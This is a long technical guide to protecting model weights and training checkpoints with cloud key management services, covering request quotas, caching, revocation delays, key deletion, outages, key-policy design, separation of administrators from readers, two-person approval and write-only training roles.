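A server with a 100-gigabit network connection needs at least 160 seconds to download 2 TB of weights. If 500 servers did this at full speed in 64 MiB ranges, they would make about 93,000 KMS calls a second. That is just within the limit in the largest regions, as long as nothing else in the account is using the KMS. In a region with a limit of 10,000 calls a second, a restart that should take under three minutes would take 25. With one data key per file, the same servers would average only 800 calls a second, though calls would spike at the start if every server opened all its files at once.

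The KMS rejects calls over the limit until the next second begins. Programs have to retry, preferably after a random delay so that they don't all retry at once. Meanwhile, the KMS could also reject data-key requests from a training job in the same account and region, and the job would fail to save. One save needs 2,048 requests, which is well within the ordinary limits but too many for a custom key store if they all arrive in one second.

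A simple remedy is to run training and inference in separate AWS accounts. AWS counts each call against the request quota of the account that makes it, even if the key belongs to another account. For the same reason, spreading the keys over several accounts doesn't help if all the jobs run in one.

Google Cloud Storage avoids most of this problem. According to Google Cloud, encryption and decryption by Cloud Storage don't count against the customer's KMS quota unless the key is in dedicated hardware or outside Google, rather than held in software by the KMS.

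### Caching with S3 Bucket Keys

S3 Bucket Keys reduce the number of KMS calls by adding a key between the wrapping key and the data keys. The KMS generates a key for the bucket, which S3 keeps for a limited time and uses to create the data keys for individual files, so it doesn't need to call the KMS for each one. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, this can cut KMS costs by up to 99 per cent.

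In the worked example, that would reduce the cost of range reads from about $1,350 a month to about $14. The saving depends partly on how many different identities make requests. S3 treats callers with the same role and the same restrictions as one requester, so 500 servers that share both should still see a large saving.

But AWS states that when S3 reuses a bucket-level key, the request doesn't reach the KMS and isn't checked against the key policy. This weakens S3's main advantage over Google Cloud Storage and Azure Storage. S3 still fetches the key at least once for each requester, so a role that has never had permission to decrypt should fail on its first attempt. A role that loses permission after reading one file can presumably keep reading others until S3 discards the key, and AWS doesn't specify how long that takes.

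A developer can measure the delay with a test role. The role reads a shard, an administrator revokes its decrypt permission, and the role keeps requesting shards until a request fails. It is best to repeat the test at different times of day and allow a generous margin, because AWS doesn't guarantee a particular delay.

Bucket Keys also change the encryption context, a label that S3 normally sets to the address of the file, to the address of the bucket. A key policy that uses file addresses to let an evaluation job decrypt only one training run's files will stop working, so AWS tells customers to rewrite such policies before they turn the feature on. If several runs share a bucket and a wrapping key, the rewritten key policy can't use file addresses to limit the job to one run. The KMS log also has fewer entries, and these show only the bucket.

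These disadvantages matter less for inference weights than for training checkpoints, because the inference servers usually share one role, read the same files, and make most of the calls. A developer could therefore turn on Bucket Keys for the bucket with the inference weights and leave them off for checkpoints. The bucket's setting is only a default, and an upload request can override it. Changing the setting doesn't affect files already in the bucket until someone copies them.

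Client-side encryption can give the same saving without a cache inside S3. A server makes one decrypt call and keeps the model's data key in memory while it loads the weights, so it can decrypt any number of ranges. The developer decides when the program erases the key. AWS's library for client-side encryption includes a data-key cache, which AWS recommends to customers who exceed their request limit.

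### A five-minute cache at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, which fine-tunes and runs models for customers, uses envelope encryption with a separate data key for each dataset or checkpoint. The customer keeps the wrapping key in their own Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account and allows Fireworks to encrypt and decrypt with it but not to administer it. After the customer's KMS unwraps a data key, Fireworks caches the data key for about five minutes.

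If the customer disables the wrapping key, new jobs fail immediately. A running job continues until its cached key expires, then fails closed, meaning that it stops because it can no longer get permission. The same happens if the customer's KMS is unreachable for longer than the cache lasts.

Stopping is the safe choice after a revocation, but it could be very expensive after a network fault. A job training a large model on thousands of processors could instead keep training on the weights in its memory and retry the save until the KMS is available again. It still could not load or save anything without permission. The developer would have to make the job stop if the KMS denies a request, and keep training only if the KMS does not respond.

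A five-minute cache wouldn't reduce the number of key management service calls in the worked example. Checkpoint saves are 30 minutes apart, so the cached keys would expire long before the next one, and each new shard needs a new data key anyway. An inference server that loads its weights in 160 seconds needs its data key only once. The cache is more useful to a job that reads many pieces of the same dataset.

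Even five minutes may be long enough for a theft. A 100-gigabit connection can transfer 3.75 TB in that time, nearly twice the size of the inference weights. An intruder with a cached key and a fast connection out of the cluster could finish copying the model after the customer had disabled the wrapping key. An intruder who copies the data key from memory can also keep using it after the cached copy expires, so the developer still needs to limit outgoing traffic.

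In Fireworks' scheme, the customer's key currently protects training data and intermediate checkpoints but not the final weights, which are the most useful product of the job. Fireworks lists encryption of the final weights as "coming soon". The scheme also supports only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

### How quickly a revocation takes effect

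A KMS runs on many machines, and a change to a key takes time to reach them all. AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* gives a typical delay of less than a few seconds, although some changes take several minutes. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* says that a disabled key version usually remains usable for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours. Removing an identity's permission to use the key takes effect within seconds.

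| Action | When access ends |
|---|---|
| Disable a key on AWS | Usually within seconds, sometimes after several minutes |
| Disable a key version on Google Cloud | Usually within a minute, exceptionally after several hours |
| Remove permission to use a key on Google Cloud | Within seconds |
| Disable a customer's key used by Fireworks | Immediately for new jobs, after about five minutes for running ones |
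| Remove a reader's right to decrypt on S3 with Bucket Keys | When S3 discards the bucket-level key |

In an emergency on Google Cloud, a security team should therefore remove the permission first, then disable the key. If Cloud Storage does the decryption, the team should remove the permission from Cloud Storage's service agent.

None of these actions affects a data key that a machine has already unwrapped. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk volume attached to a server. The KMS unwraps the volume's data key when the server attaches the volume, and the server's hardware keeps the data key while the volume is attached. Disabling the wrapping key has no immediate effect, but the next attempt to attach the volume fails.

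If an inference server stores its weights on such a volume, its software can restart after a crash and reload the model while the wrapping key is disabled. To stop the server, a security team has to shut it down or detach the volume in addition to disabling the key. Otherwise the team may see failed decrypt calls in the log and conclude that the model is offline, while servers that were already running continue to answer requests.

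Permissions that expire when a job ends reduce the number of emergencies in which someone has to revoke access by hand.

### Rotation doesn't change old checkpoints

Rotating a wrapping key gives it new cryptographic material under the same name and policy, but doesn't revoke anyone's access. After a rotation, Google Cloud Storage encrypts new files with the new key version and keeps the old versions to decrypt existing files. Fireworks also leaves existing data as it is. A thief with a stolen machine identity can still decrypt both old and new checkpoints because the policy hasn't changed.

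Rotating a KMS key limits how much data each version of its key material protects, which helps in the unlikely event that someone extracts one version from the KMS, but not if a data key leaks.

Moving existing checkpoints to a different wrapping key takes a separate operation. With client-side encryption on AWS, the developer can ask the KMS to unwrap a data key and rewrap it under the new wrapping key without returning it in plain form. For the 14 TB checkpoint, this takes 2,048 calls, costs about a cent, and leaves the shards unchanged. Anyone who has copied the old wrapped data keys can still use them until the developer disables the old wrapping key.

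If a data key has leaked, the developer has to encrypt the shard again under a new data key and delete the old file. This doesn't protect copies of the old file that the thief has already made. The example run writes 672 TB a day, so a developer who kept all of its checkpoints for a month would have 20 PB to rewrite. On Google Cloud Storage, even changing the wrapping key means rewriting every file. It is therefore much easier to give a run its own wrapping key at the start than to separate its checkpoints from those of other runs later.

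### Deleting a key to destroy old checkpoints

A developer who writes 672 TB of checkpoints a day will delete most of them soon afterwards. Deleting the files removes only the copies that someone knows about. Crypto-shredding means deleting the wrapping key, which makes every copy that still depends on it unreadable, including forgotten backups and stolen encrypted files. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS with Autokey* lists crypto-shredding as an option for data under Cloud KMS keys but not for data under Google's default encryption.

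Crypto-shredding works well if each training run has its own wrapping key. At the end of the run, the developer copies the few checkpoints worth keeping to an archive that uses a different key, tests that they load, and deletes the original key. Decrypted copies stay readable after that, as do encrypted copies whose data keys someone has already unwrapped and kept. Retention rules can also delay the key's deletion. If a rule on Google Cloud Storage prevents anyone from deleting a file until a certain date, Google won't let the customer destroy the key version that encrypts the file until that date.

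Cloud providers deliberately delay key deletion. AWS waits between 7 and 30 days before it deletes a key. Nobody can decrypt with the key during this period, but an administrator can still cancel the deletion. According to Microsoft, soft-delete in Azure Key Vault keeps deleted keys recoverable for a period such as 90 days.

AWS makes an exception if the developer generated the key material and imported it into the KMS. The developer can then delete the material immediately and restore the key by importing the same material again. This is a fast way to shut off access, but the developer has to store a copy of the key material outside the KMS, where the key policy doesn't protect it.

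### Deleting the wrong key

AWS can't recover a deleted key, so deleting the wrong one could destroy a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The waiting period before deletion helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. With 500 server starts a day, somebody would notice within minutes that the key for the inference weights no longer worked, but an archived checkpoint might go a year without anyone trying to open it.

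In 2026, AWS began recording when each key was last used, with tracking in most regions from 23 April. It also introduced a policy condition that can block deletion of any key used within a chosen number of days. AWS warns that an unused key may still be needed, for example to recover data after a disaster. Similarly, the key for an archived checkpoint may go unused for years and still be the only way to open the final weights of a retired model. Before deleting a key, the developer should search the storage for files whose data keys depend on it.

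AWS's sample policy also prevents anyone from disabling a key used in the past 365 days. That would be a serious mistake for a checkpoint key, because the security team needs to be able to disable the key immediately if a thief is using it. The developer should apply the condition only to deletion.

Disabling a key is also the best way to test whether it is still needed. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* recommends disabling as a safe alternative to deletion because an administrator can easily reverse it. If nothing fails for several months and the search finds no files worth keeping, the developer can schedule the key for deletion. AWS also recommends limiting who can schedule deletion, requiring a second authentication factor, and setting an alarm for any attempt to use a key awaiting deletion.

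### When the KMS is unavailable

A KMS outage doesn't affect inference servers that already have the weights in memory, but it prevents new servers from loading them. On 31 March 2022, Google's KMS returned errors in part of the United States for 2 hours and 58 minutes. According to the preliminary analysis in Google Cloud's *us multiregion* (2022), a large batch job had suddenly increased the number of files it was reading from Cloud Storage. Each read depended on the KMS, and the load overwhelmed it. Most of the errors affected a single project.

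Hundreds of inference servers loading a model at the same time could produce a similar surge. Starting them in small groups, with one data key per model, would make this much less likely.

In the worked example, about 62 servers would have tried to start during an outage of that length, and the training job would have missed five or six saves. If the job crashed as often as Meta's Llama 3 run, which had nearly eight unexpected failures a day, it would have crashed about once during the outage, on average. After a crash, it could not have restarted until the KMS recovered, unless another machine had an unencrypted copy of the checkpoint in memory.

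A KMS in the same region as the storage often fails together with it, so it adds less downtime than the total length of its outages. On 20 August 2026, maintenance on fibre-optic cables caused congestion in Google's Oregon region for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) lists the KMS among more than two dozen affected services, including Cloud Storage and the virtual machine service. Many inference servers would have had trouble starting even with unencrypted weights. A KMS in another region or at another company can fail while everything else is working.

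Software can also make an outage worse by reacting badly to it. During an Azure outage on 29 January 2019, Microsoft's code deleted databases belonging to some customers who controlled their encryption keys through Key Vault. BornCity's *Azure Active Directory outage & RCA for Azure Cloud hicups* reproduces Microsoft's explanation that this happened after Key Vault became unreachable. The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* (2019) reported that Microsoft restored the databases from a copy that was five minutes old, so customers lost any changes made after that copy.

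The same could happen to checkpoints if a clean-up program assumes that any it can't open are damaged and deletes them. During a KMS outage, it would delete good ones. The program should delete a checkpoint only after it has obtained the data key and found that the contents are corrupt.

A developer who can't accept several hours without new servers can keep spare servers running with the weights already loaded. This needs no additional permissions, but the spare processors are expensive. A cheaper option on AWS is to copy the wrapping key to a second region, for another $1 a month, and store a copy of the encrypted weights there. The second key has its own policy, so anyone revoking access has to remember to do it in both regions.

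## Separating key administrators from key users

A key policy can't protect a checkpoint if the wrong people can change it. No one should be able to both change a wrapping key's policy and read the weights. Then a thief who takes over a key administrator's account gets no weights. If the thief takes over an evaluation job instead, they can copy what the job reads, but they can't give an outside account decryption access that would continue after the developer shuts the job down.

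AWS alone can't prevent key administrators from using the key, because anyone with permission to change a key's policy can add themselves to it. A developer can still set up access so that an administrator needs a second person's help to reach the weights and other people are notified of the attempt.

### How AWS decides a request

AWS KMS evaluates several kinds of rule together when a caller asks to use a key:

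- the key policy
- account policies, which AWS calls IAM policies and which belong to the user or role making the request
- grants, each of which lets one identity use one key
- organisation policies and network endpoint policies, which can take permissions away but can't add any

Nobody starts with access. According to AWS, even the identity that created the key and the account's root user (the login that owns the whole account) have no rights to a key until a rule gives them some. For a caller in the same account as the key, the decision comes down to this:

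allowed = (the key policy allows it, or a grant allows it, or the key policy delegates to account policies and one of them allows it) and no rule denies it

A key policy delegates access control to account policies if it contains the general statement that came first in the policy in Grzelak's experiment. Without that statement, an account policy that allows decryption has no effect, but one that denies decryption still applies.

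Suppose an evaluation role has an account policy that lets it decrypt with every key, and the key policy for a new model doesn't mention the role. If the key policy delegates access control to account policies, the role can decrypt the new model's checkpoints. Otherwise, the role gets an error. If the key policy instead explicitly denied decryption to the role, no account policy or grant could override the denial.

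A caller in a different account from the key needs permission from both accounts. The key's account must allow the request through the key policy or a grant, and the caller's account must allow it through an account policy.

These rules make it hard to determine who can decrypt the final weights. AWS tells customers to check the key policy, every grant on the key and potentially every account policy. If a key is shared between accounts through AWS Resource Access Manager, that service writes a second key policy. This second policy can only allow actions, and a denial in the main policy overrides it. An auditor who reads only the main policy could miss some users who can decrypt the weights.

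### The default key policy

AWS's *Default key policy* explains that a key's default policy depends on how the key is created. A key created by a program gets a single statement, which lets account policies grant access to the key. A key created through the AWS website also gets one statement for key administrators and, if it is an ordinary encryption key, two for key users.

The delegating statement applies to "root", which here means the whole account, not just the root user. It lets the account's administrators grant every KMS permission, including the right to decrypt, through account policies, but doesn't give any user or role access directly. An administrator who can edit account policies can therefore decrypt the checkpoints without changing the key policy, and an alarm on key policy changes would not go off.

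AWS has an automated check for account policies that allow decryption with every key. According to AWS, the check ignores any conditions in the policy and doesn't cover policies that AWS writes, or inline policies, which are part of a single user or role.

The administrator statement lets named roles change the key policy, create and revoke grants, enable and disable the key, manage its tags and aliases, and schedule its deletion. It doesn't let them encrypt or decrypt, so the statement itself separates administrators from users. But AWS warns that administrators can give themselves and others permissions that the policy doesn't list, either by changing the policy or by creating a grant. If they lost only the right to change the policy, they could still do this with a grant. For this reason, AWS compares the security implications of the two permissions.

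The statement also uses wildcards, such as one covering every operation whose name begins with "Create", so administrators can immediately use any new operation AWS adds that fits the pattern. Administrators can also copy some keys to another region, and could presumably name themselves as readers in the copy's separate policy.

Tags and aliases are easier to overlook. A tag is a label on a key, such as Purpose = Test, and an account policy can allow decryption with every key that carries it. Anyone who can tag keys could add that label to the key for the final weights. AWS warns that administrators who can't change policies or create grants may still control access this way. The permission to tag keys is also common. AWS's *Controlling access to tags* says a ready-made policy for KMS "power users" lets them tag and untag every key the account can access.

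The remaining two statements are for key users. One allows them to encrypt, decrypt, request data keys and re-encrypt. Re-encryption is useful for moving old checkpoints to a new wrapping key, but a reader who can also encrypt under their own key could re-encrypt a checkpoint's data keys under it and then control who can unwrap them. For any shard whose encrypted copy the reader can keep, this has much the same effect as changing the key policy.

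The last statement lets key users create grants, but only through AWS services that need them, for example to attach an encrypted disk to a server. By default it covers every AWS service that uses grants. Downloads from S3 don't depend on this statement, because S3 makes the decrypt call using the reader's permissions.

### A corrected policy

A stricter policy for a checkpoint key could follow this outline, using AWS's names for the operations:

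```
ALLOW  root user only               GetKeyPolicy, PutKeyPolicy
ALLOW  policy-admin role            GetKeyPolicy, PutKeyPolicy,
                                    DescribeKey, EnableKey
ALLOW  incident role                DescribeKey, DisableKey,
                                    ListGrants, RevokeGrant
ALLOW  training role                GenerateDataKey
ALLOW  evaluation, inference roles  Decrypt
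DENY   everyone except the          Decrypt, ReEncryptFrom
       evaluation, inference roles
```

The first line replaces the delegating statement. AWS's *How can I prevent IAM policies from allowing a user or role* adds a condition that restricts the statement to the actual root user, so account policies can no longer give anyone access. That version still gives the root user full rights to the key, including decryption, while the outline lets the root user only read and change the policy. A thief with the root login could still get to the weights, but only after changing the policy, which an alarm can detect.

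The final denial is there mainly because of grants. If someone creates a grant that lets a new role decrypt, the denial overrides it until they also change the key policy. A grant for a job still works if the job runs under one of the listed roles.

Each change has a price:

| Change | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Stop delegating to account policies | Every new reader needs a change to the key policy, which has a limit of 32 KB |
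| List administrators' operations without wildcards | Someone has to add new operations by hand |
| Leave out deletion and the creation of grants | Either one needs a policy change first |
| Leave out re-encryption | Moving checkpoints to another wrapping key needs temporary permission |
| Leave out grants through AWS services | Nobody can use the key for encrypted server disks |
| Deny decryption to everyone not listed | A new reader must appear in two places, and a missing entry stops the job |

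A team will notice the first drawback most. In return, a developer who uses the key policy alone has the full scope of access in a single document, according to AWS's *KMS key access and permissions*. Grants would be an exception, but the outlined policy lets nobody create them. If the software that launches jobs needs to create grants, the developer can use AWS's grant conditions to limit who can receive them.

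The AWS conditions that check a key's tags work only in account policies. If the key policy doesn't let account policies grant access, adding a tag can't give anyone access to the key. Removing a tag could still lift a denial that depends on it, so it is safer to write denials that don't depend on tags.

A developer should test the finished policy, because some mistakes produce no error. According to AWS's *PutKeyPolicy*, a program can successfully upload a statement that lacks its list of actions or resources, but the statement has no effect. If the deny statement had this fault, every permitted job would still run normally and nobody would notice the problem. After every policy change, the developer should try to decrypt a shard using a role that shouldn't have access to the weights, ideally one with a grant that would allow decryption if the deny statement weren't there.

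### Whoever controls the roles controls the key

The corrected policy names roles, and someone else decides who can assume them. In one of AWS's examples, a user named Bob can decrypt with a key whose policy doesn't mention him, because a role named Engineering has permission and the role's separate trust policy lets him assume it.

An administrator who can edit the evaluation role's trust policy can gain read access to the weights without any change to the key. An engineer who can change the evaluation job's code can do the same, because the job decrypts the weights and passes them to whatever code runs next. Both count as readers for this separation, so neither should be able to change the key policy.

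The developer has to separate people as well as roles. If the same engineer can assume both the policy-admin role and the evaluation role, a policy that correctly separates the roles still won't protect the checkpoints from that engineer, or from anyone who steals their laptop while they're logged in.

Key administrators who give themselves the right to decrypt still need the encrypted shards. If they have no access to the checkpoint storage, they have to persuade or trick someone who does, or give the right to decrypt to an identity that can already read the storage. Withholding storage access is probably the most useful restriction on key administrators, because it doesn't depend on the key policy, which they can rewrite.

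### Keys that nobody can manage

A key policy can also be too strict. AWS gives the example of a policy that gives only one user access to the key. If someone deletes that user, nobody can change the policy, and the customer has to ask AWS Support to restore access.

AWS tries to prevent this by refusing a new policy that wouldn't allow the caller to change it again. The check covers only the caller's access at the time of the request. AWS would accept a policy that names one administrator role, and someone could delete that role the next day. Callers can also turn off the check, but AWS recommends this only if they mean to give up their own right to change the policy.

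The corrected policy includes the root user for this situation, because nobody can delete the root user without closing the account. AWS also advises testing a new administrator's permissions before removing the old one.

A lockout wouldn't take a model offline, because the existing key policy would still let inference servers load the weights. But during a theft, nobody could disable the key or remove a reader from its policy. The developer could still cut off individual roles with account policies, which can deny access even if the key policy allows it.

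Because customers can recover control of a key through AWS Support, they can't make a key policy permanent, even by removing every administrator. AWS doesn't specify in its key policy documentation what evidence Support asks for. A thief might try to pass as the account's owner, so the developer should protect the root user's email address and the account's contact details as carefully as the key itself. For some backups, AWS has begun to offer an alternative to recovery through Support. If a customer loses access to an account, a team of approvers the customer chose in advance can authorise access to the backup from another account.

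### The Key Vault Contributor role in Azure

Azure had the same weakness, but it was harder to see because Microsoft's documentation was wrong. Key Vault Contributor is a standard role for managing vaults, the containers that hold keys and other secrets. Microsoft described it as giving no access to the secrets, keys or certificates inside. *Escalating privileges to read secrets with Azure Key Vault access policies* (2024), from the security and monitoring company Datadog, showed that this was false for vaults that used Azure's older permission model. In that model, the list of who may use a vault's contents is one of the vault's settings. Anyone with the role could edit those settings and add themselves to the list.

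Datadog reported this to Microsoft on 25 October 2024. Six days later, Microsoft added a warning to the role's documentation. On 11 November it closed the case, saying that the behaviour "is not a vulnerability" because contributors are meant to be able to manage access policies.

Microsoft had a point, because AWS's key administrators can do the same thing by design. But AWS puts its warning beside the administrator statement, while an Azure customer who read the role's description before 31 October 2024 would have believed that the separation existed. For checkpoints, the finding matters most with client-side encryption, because the wrapped data keys are in storage and a contributor who could also read that storage could have unwrapped them.

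Microsoft recommends its newer model, role-based access control, which grants the right to use a vault's contents through separate role assignments that a contributor can't make. Microsoft says this model is now the default for vaults created with version 2026-02-01 or later of the management interface. Existing vaults will keep the model they have, even after older versions of the interface retire on 27 February 2027. Customers can still choose the older model for new vaults. A developer with an Azure vault from before 2026 should therefore check which model it uses.

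A contributor can't undo the protection by switching a vault back to the older permission model, because that change requires permission to assign roles. People who have that permission, such as the owner of the Azure subscription, can still assign themselves the right to decrypt. The newer model reduces the number of administrators who can do this, but none of these systems can do more without involving a second person.

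### A separate account for keys

The simplest way to enforce the separation on AWS is to put the wrapping keys in their own account. AWS doesn't let anyone change a key policy from a different account, so an administrator with full control of the training account can't change the policy of a key in the key account, even if that policy mistakenly allows it. Cross-account permissions are essentially limited to using a key and managing its grants.

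The key policy should name individual roles in the training account. AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* shows how to do this and how to name the whole account instead. Naming the whole account would let its administrators decide who can decrypt the checkpoints, much like the delegating statement in the default key policy.

AWS generally recommends starting with keys in the same accounts as the data, because local administrators best understand who needs access. It suggests a central key account for customers who can explain why they need one, and mentions that this lowers the risk of administrators extending their own privileges. Keeping a training cluster's administrators away from the keys that encrypt its weights is one reason to use a central account.

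The account that holds the keys needs to contain little else. If no jobs run there and its few users have no access to checkpoint storage, an attacker who takes over the account gets control of the keys but no encrypted shards. The attacker could still disable the keys, which would stop all checkpoint loading and saving, or change the key policy and then schedule the keys for deletion. The account therefore needs strong protection even though it holds no weights.

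What a separate account doesn't fix is control of the reader roles, which remain in the training account.

### Organisation-wide denials

A company with several AWS accounts can group them in an organisation and set policies that apply to all of them. For example, a policy could prevent everyone except a single deployment role from changing the trust policies of the evaluation and inference roles. The training account's administrators couldn't override it.

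The same method can protect the key account by stopping every identity except the policy-admin role from changing key policies or creating grants. Another type of organisation policy applies to the keys themselves and can deny decryption to any caller outside the company, even if someone adds an outside account to the key policy by mistake. AWS's *Amazon KMS keys* notes that this type of policy doesn't apply to the keys that AWS manages for a customer. This is one more reason to use customer-managed keys for checkpoints.

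Organisation policies don't restrict the management account that writes them, so checkpoint keys should not be kept in that account. The policies also create a new group of people who could remove the restrictions. This is an improvement if the people who manage the organisation are different from those who manage keys and roles, because an attacker then needs control over two of the three. If one platform team manages all three, the policies will prevent accidents but not theft by a member of that team.

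### Two-person approval of policy changes

Requiring someone else's approval for policy changes directly addresses the risk that administrators will add themselves to a policy. AWS recommends an approval process for any change to existing policies, to catch accidental loss of access as well as unauthorised changes.

AWS has a multi-party approval service, but it protects only a predefined list of operations (AWS, *What is Multi-party approval?*, 2026). In April 2026, AWS (2026) extended it to AWS Payment Cryptography, a separate key service for payment data, where the only operation AWS lists is the import of a root certificate. If the customer turns the feature on, at least two people must be able to approve the import, and the requester needs their approval even with all the usual permissions. The documentation for changing a KMS key policy mentions no equivalent, so a developer who wants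 one has to build it.

The usual way is to keep the key policy in a version-controlled file:

1. An engineer proposes a change to the file.
2. A second person, who isn't a reader of the weights, reviews and approves it.
3. An automated deployment program uploads the new policy under the policy-admin role.
4. No person can assume that role, so nobody can skip the review.

This gives two-person control as long as nobody can bypass the deployment program. Anyone who can change the program's code, take its credentials or approve their own proposal is a key administrator, whatever their job title.

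An administrator who can reset an approver's password can also bypass the second approval by logging in as the approver and supplying it themselves. Since February 2026, AWS has required approvers in its own product to enter a one-time code from their email when they vote, to stop identity administrators from impersonating them (AWS, 2026). The code helps only if those administrators don't also run the company's email. A physical security key would be stronger if each approver registers theirs in person and the login administrators can't replace it alone.

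A simpler method is enough for the root user. AWS suggests giving the password to one person and the second-factor device to another, so that neither can log in alone. Once logged in, the root user can do anything, so both people should be present until the session ends. That would be too slow for weekly policy changes but is reasonable for a login that nobody should need more than once a year.

### Quorum control of hardware modules

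A hardware security module stores keys and uses them internally, without releasing them. Many can require a quorum for administrative tasks, such as three of five custodians, each with their own card or credential. This is stricter than ordinary two-person approval because the device enforces it and no cloud administrator can turn it off.

A developer can connect AWS KMS to their own cluster of hardware modules and require a quorum to manage the cluster. The quorum would stop someone from exporting the wrapping key or taking over the module, but this kind of theft is less likely than an administrator adding a reader to the key policy. AWS KMS already keeps its keys in validated hardware modules, which AWS says are designed to prevent even its own operators from extracting them. One administrator could still add a reader despite the quorum, because requests to decrypt still go through the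 KMS, which checks only the key policy that the administrator can change. This setup is also limited to 1,800 calls a second.

Requiring a quorum of custodians to approve use of the key itself would protect the weights more directly. That can't work for inference servers that start 500 times a day, but it could suit the key for an archived model that someone opens once a year, when spending an afternoon gathering three custodians is acceptable.

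### Alerts on changes to access

Alerts make it difficult to change a key policy secretly, although they can't prevent the change. AWS records every key policy change, and customers can set a rule that sends an alert when one occurs. The rule should also cover new grants, changes to tags and aliases, and changes to the trust policies of the reader roles. Someone other than the key administrators should receive the alerts and control the rule, because a dishonest administrator could otherwise turn it off.

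Two-person approval makes the alerts much easier to interpret. Every legitimate change has a matching approved proposal, so a program can look for the proposal and raise an alarm only when it is missing. Without two-person approval, the security team has to ask the administrator what each change was for, and will soon stop asking.

AWS also has a tool, IAM Access Analyzer, that reports when a key policy or grant gives access to someone outside the company. Because it treats everyone inside as trusted, it would catch an administrator who added an outside account, but not one who added their own role.

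The main weakness of alerts is that people may respond too slowly. A thief with a fast connection can copy the inference weights in under three minutes, so someone who reads the alert after ten minutes would be too late to prevent the theft. An automatic response, such as disabling the key after any unapproved change, would be faster. But a false alarm would take the model's servers offline, so this approach is better suited to training checkpoints than to inference weights.

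### Emergencies and small teams

Approval rules cause trouble when someone needs access quickly. Suppose a training run on 10,000 processors, at $2 an hour each, crashes at night and can't restart because its new role isn't in the key policy. Every hour spent waiting for a second approver costs $20,000. If this happens a few times, the engineers will demand a way around the rule and probably get one.

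The delay matters most for giving access, and much less for removing it if the developer plans for removal separately. Uploading a new key policy replaces the whole document, so AWS can't restrict a role to changes that only remove readers. But the incident role in the corrected policy can disable the key or revoke a grant without approval. The developer could also prepare one account policy that denies all decryption and let the incident role attach that policy to any reader role. A thief who took over the incident role could cause an outage but couldn't read anything. Only the policy-admin role can re-enable the key, so the thief couldn't reverse the security team's response either.

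Removing access through tags is less suitable for an emergency because a tag change can take up to five minutes to affect permissions, according to AWS.

For urgent additions, a developer needs approvers on call, in more than one time zone if possible. Approvers also leave the company, change jobs or stop reading their messages. In March 2026, AWS added test approvals to its own service so customers can check whether approvers respond (AWS, *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). A team with a home-made process can run the same drill by proposing a harmless change at an inconvenient hour. Testing new roles before a long run starts is also worthwhile, since most late-night policy changes fix problems that already existed during the day.

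Separation is harder for a small team, because everyone on it may work with the weights. If five engineers train, evaluate and deploy a model, then under any two-person rule the administrator, the approver or both will be able to read the weights. Full separation would mean taking one engineer off the model, which is a lot for a small team to give up for protection against its own members.

A five-person team in which everyone loads the weights can still protect itself against stolen credentials, which are a more likely danger than a malicious insider. It can put the keys in a separate account, remove the key policy statement that delegates access decisions to the account's identity policies, use separate logins for key administration and daily work, and send every policy alert to all five people. None of this takes more than a few days to set up. An attacker who takes over one engineer's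 everyday login can then read whatever that engineer can, but can't give anyone else access. Once the team has a security engineer who never loads the weights, that person is the obvious choice to approve policy changes.

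## Letting a training job save checkpoints it cannot read

A training job writes checkpoints throughout its run but reads one only when it starts or restarts. If the job can save checkpoints without permission to decrypt them, an intruder who takes it over can't use its identity to open stored checkpoints from earlier runs or other models. A key policy can't stop the intruder from stealing the model being trained, because its current weights are unencrypted in the machines' memory.

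Withholding decrypt permission is most useful for unimportant jobs. Researchers run many small experiments with hastily written code and packages from the internet, and these are probably easier to break into than the run that trains the company's main model. If all jobs share a role that can encrypt and decrypt, a malicious package in a throwaway experiment could decrypt the main model's checkpoints too.

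The corrected AWS key policy gave the training role only the GenerateDataKey permission. That is enough if the job encrypts its own shards, but large uploads fail if S3 does the encryption.

### Why a large upload to S3 needs the right to decrypt

According to AWS, an identity that uploads a file in a single request needs only the GenerateDataKey permission on the wrapping key. But S3 accepts at most 5 GB per request, and the shards in the trillion-parameter example are 6.8 GB, so the job has to use a multipart upload. This sends the file in pieces that S3 then joins, and it also requires the Decrypt permission.

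All the parts of a file share a data key, so S3 has to unwrap it repeatedly:

1. The job starts the upload. S3 requests a data key in the job's name, which takes GenerateDataKey.
2. The job sends a part. To encrypt it with the same data key, S3 has the KMS unwrap that key, which takes Decrypt.
3. The job sends the remaining parts in the same way.
4. The job asks S3 to finish. S3 has to decrypt and read the stored parts before it can join them.

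According to AWS's *CreateMultipartUpload*, a multipart upload needs the extra decrypt permission so that S3 can join the parts. AWS's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3* adds that S3 also needs it to encrypt later parts. The job never receives a plain data key during the upload. But the KMS checks the job's identity on every call, so the job itself must hold the decrypt permission, which it could also use to download old checkpoints.

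This is easy to miss in testing because AWS's command-line tool and programming libraries switch to multipart uploads automatically when a file is large. A commenter on AWS's article couldn't understand why small files uploaded successfully under the same permissions. A developer who tests a write-only job with a small file will likewise see it work, then get an "access denied" error at the first real save. The quick fix is to allow Decrypt on the whole key, which lets the job decrypt every checkpoint encrypted under it. AWS's own managed training service, SageMaker, uses a grant for writing that also permits decryption.

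One solution is to make the shards smaller. If the example job splits its checkpoint into 4,096 files of 3.4 GB, each fits in a single request and GenerateDataKey is enough. The developer has to raise the size at which the upload program switches to multipart, and a dropped connection means sending 3.4 GB again instead of one small part. Each machine would have 16 files to send in parallel, so saving shouldn't be much slower. It would also be cheaper because S3 would call the KMS only once per file, at a total of about $18 a month compared with roughly $900 for multipart uploads in 64 MiB parts.

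### Limiting the right with conditions

If the job has to use multipart uploads, the key policy can restrict how it uses Decrypt. AWS has a condition that accepts only calls made through a named service, in this case S3. Another condition checks the encryption context. S3 puts the file's address there, so a pattern can cover one run's folder:

```
ALLOW  training role for run-0417     GenerateDataKey, Decrypt
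       if the call comes through      S3
       and the file's address is in   checkpoints/run-0417/
```

Suppose an intruder has the training role's credentials, and that a mistake in the storage permissions lets the role read the whole bucket. The conditions would have these effects:

| What the intruder tries | No conditions | Service condition only | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a wrapped data key directly to the KMS | Works | Denied | Denied |
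| Download another run's shard | Works | Works | Denied |
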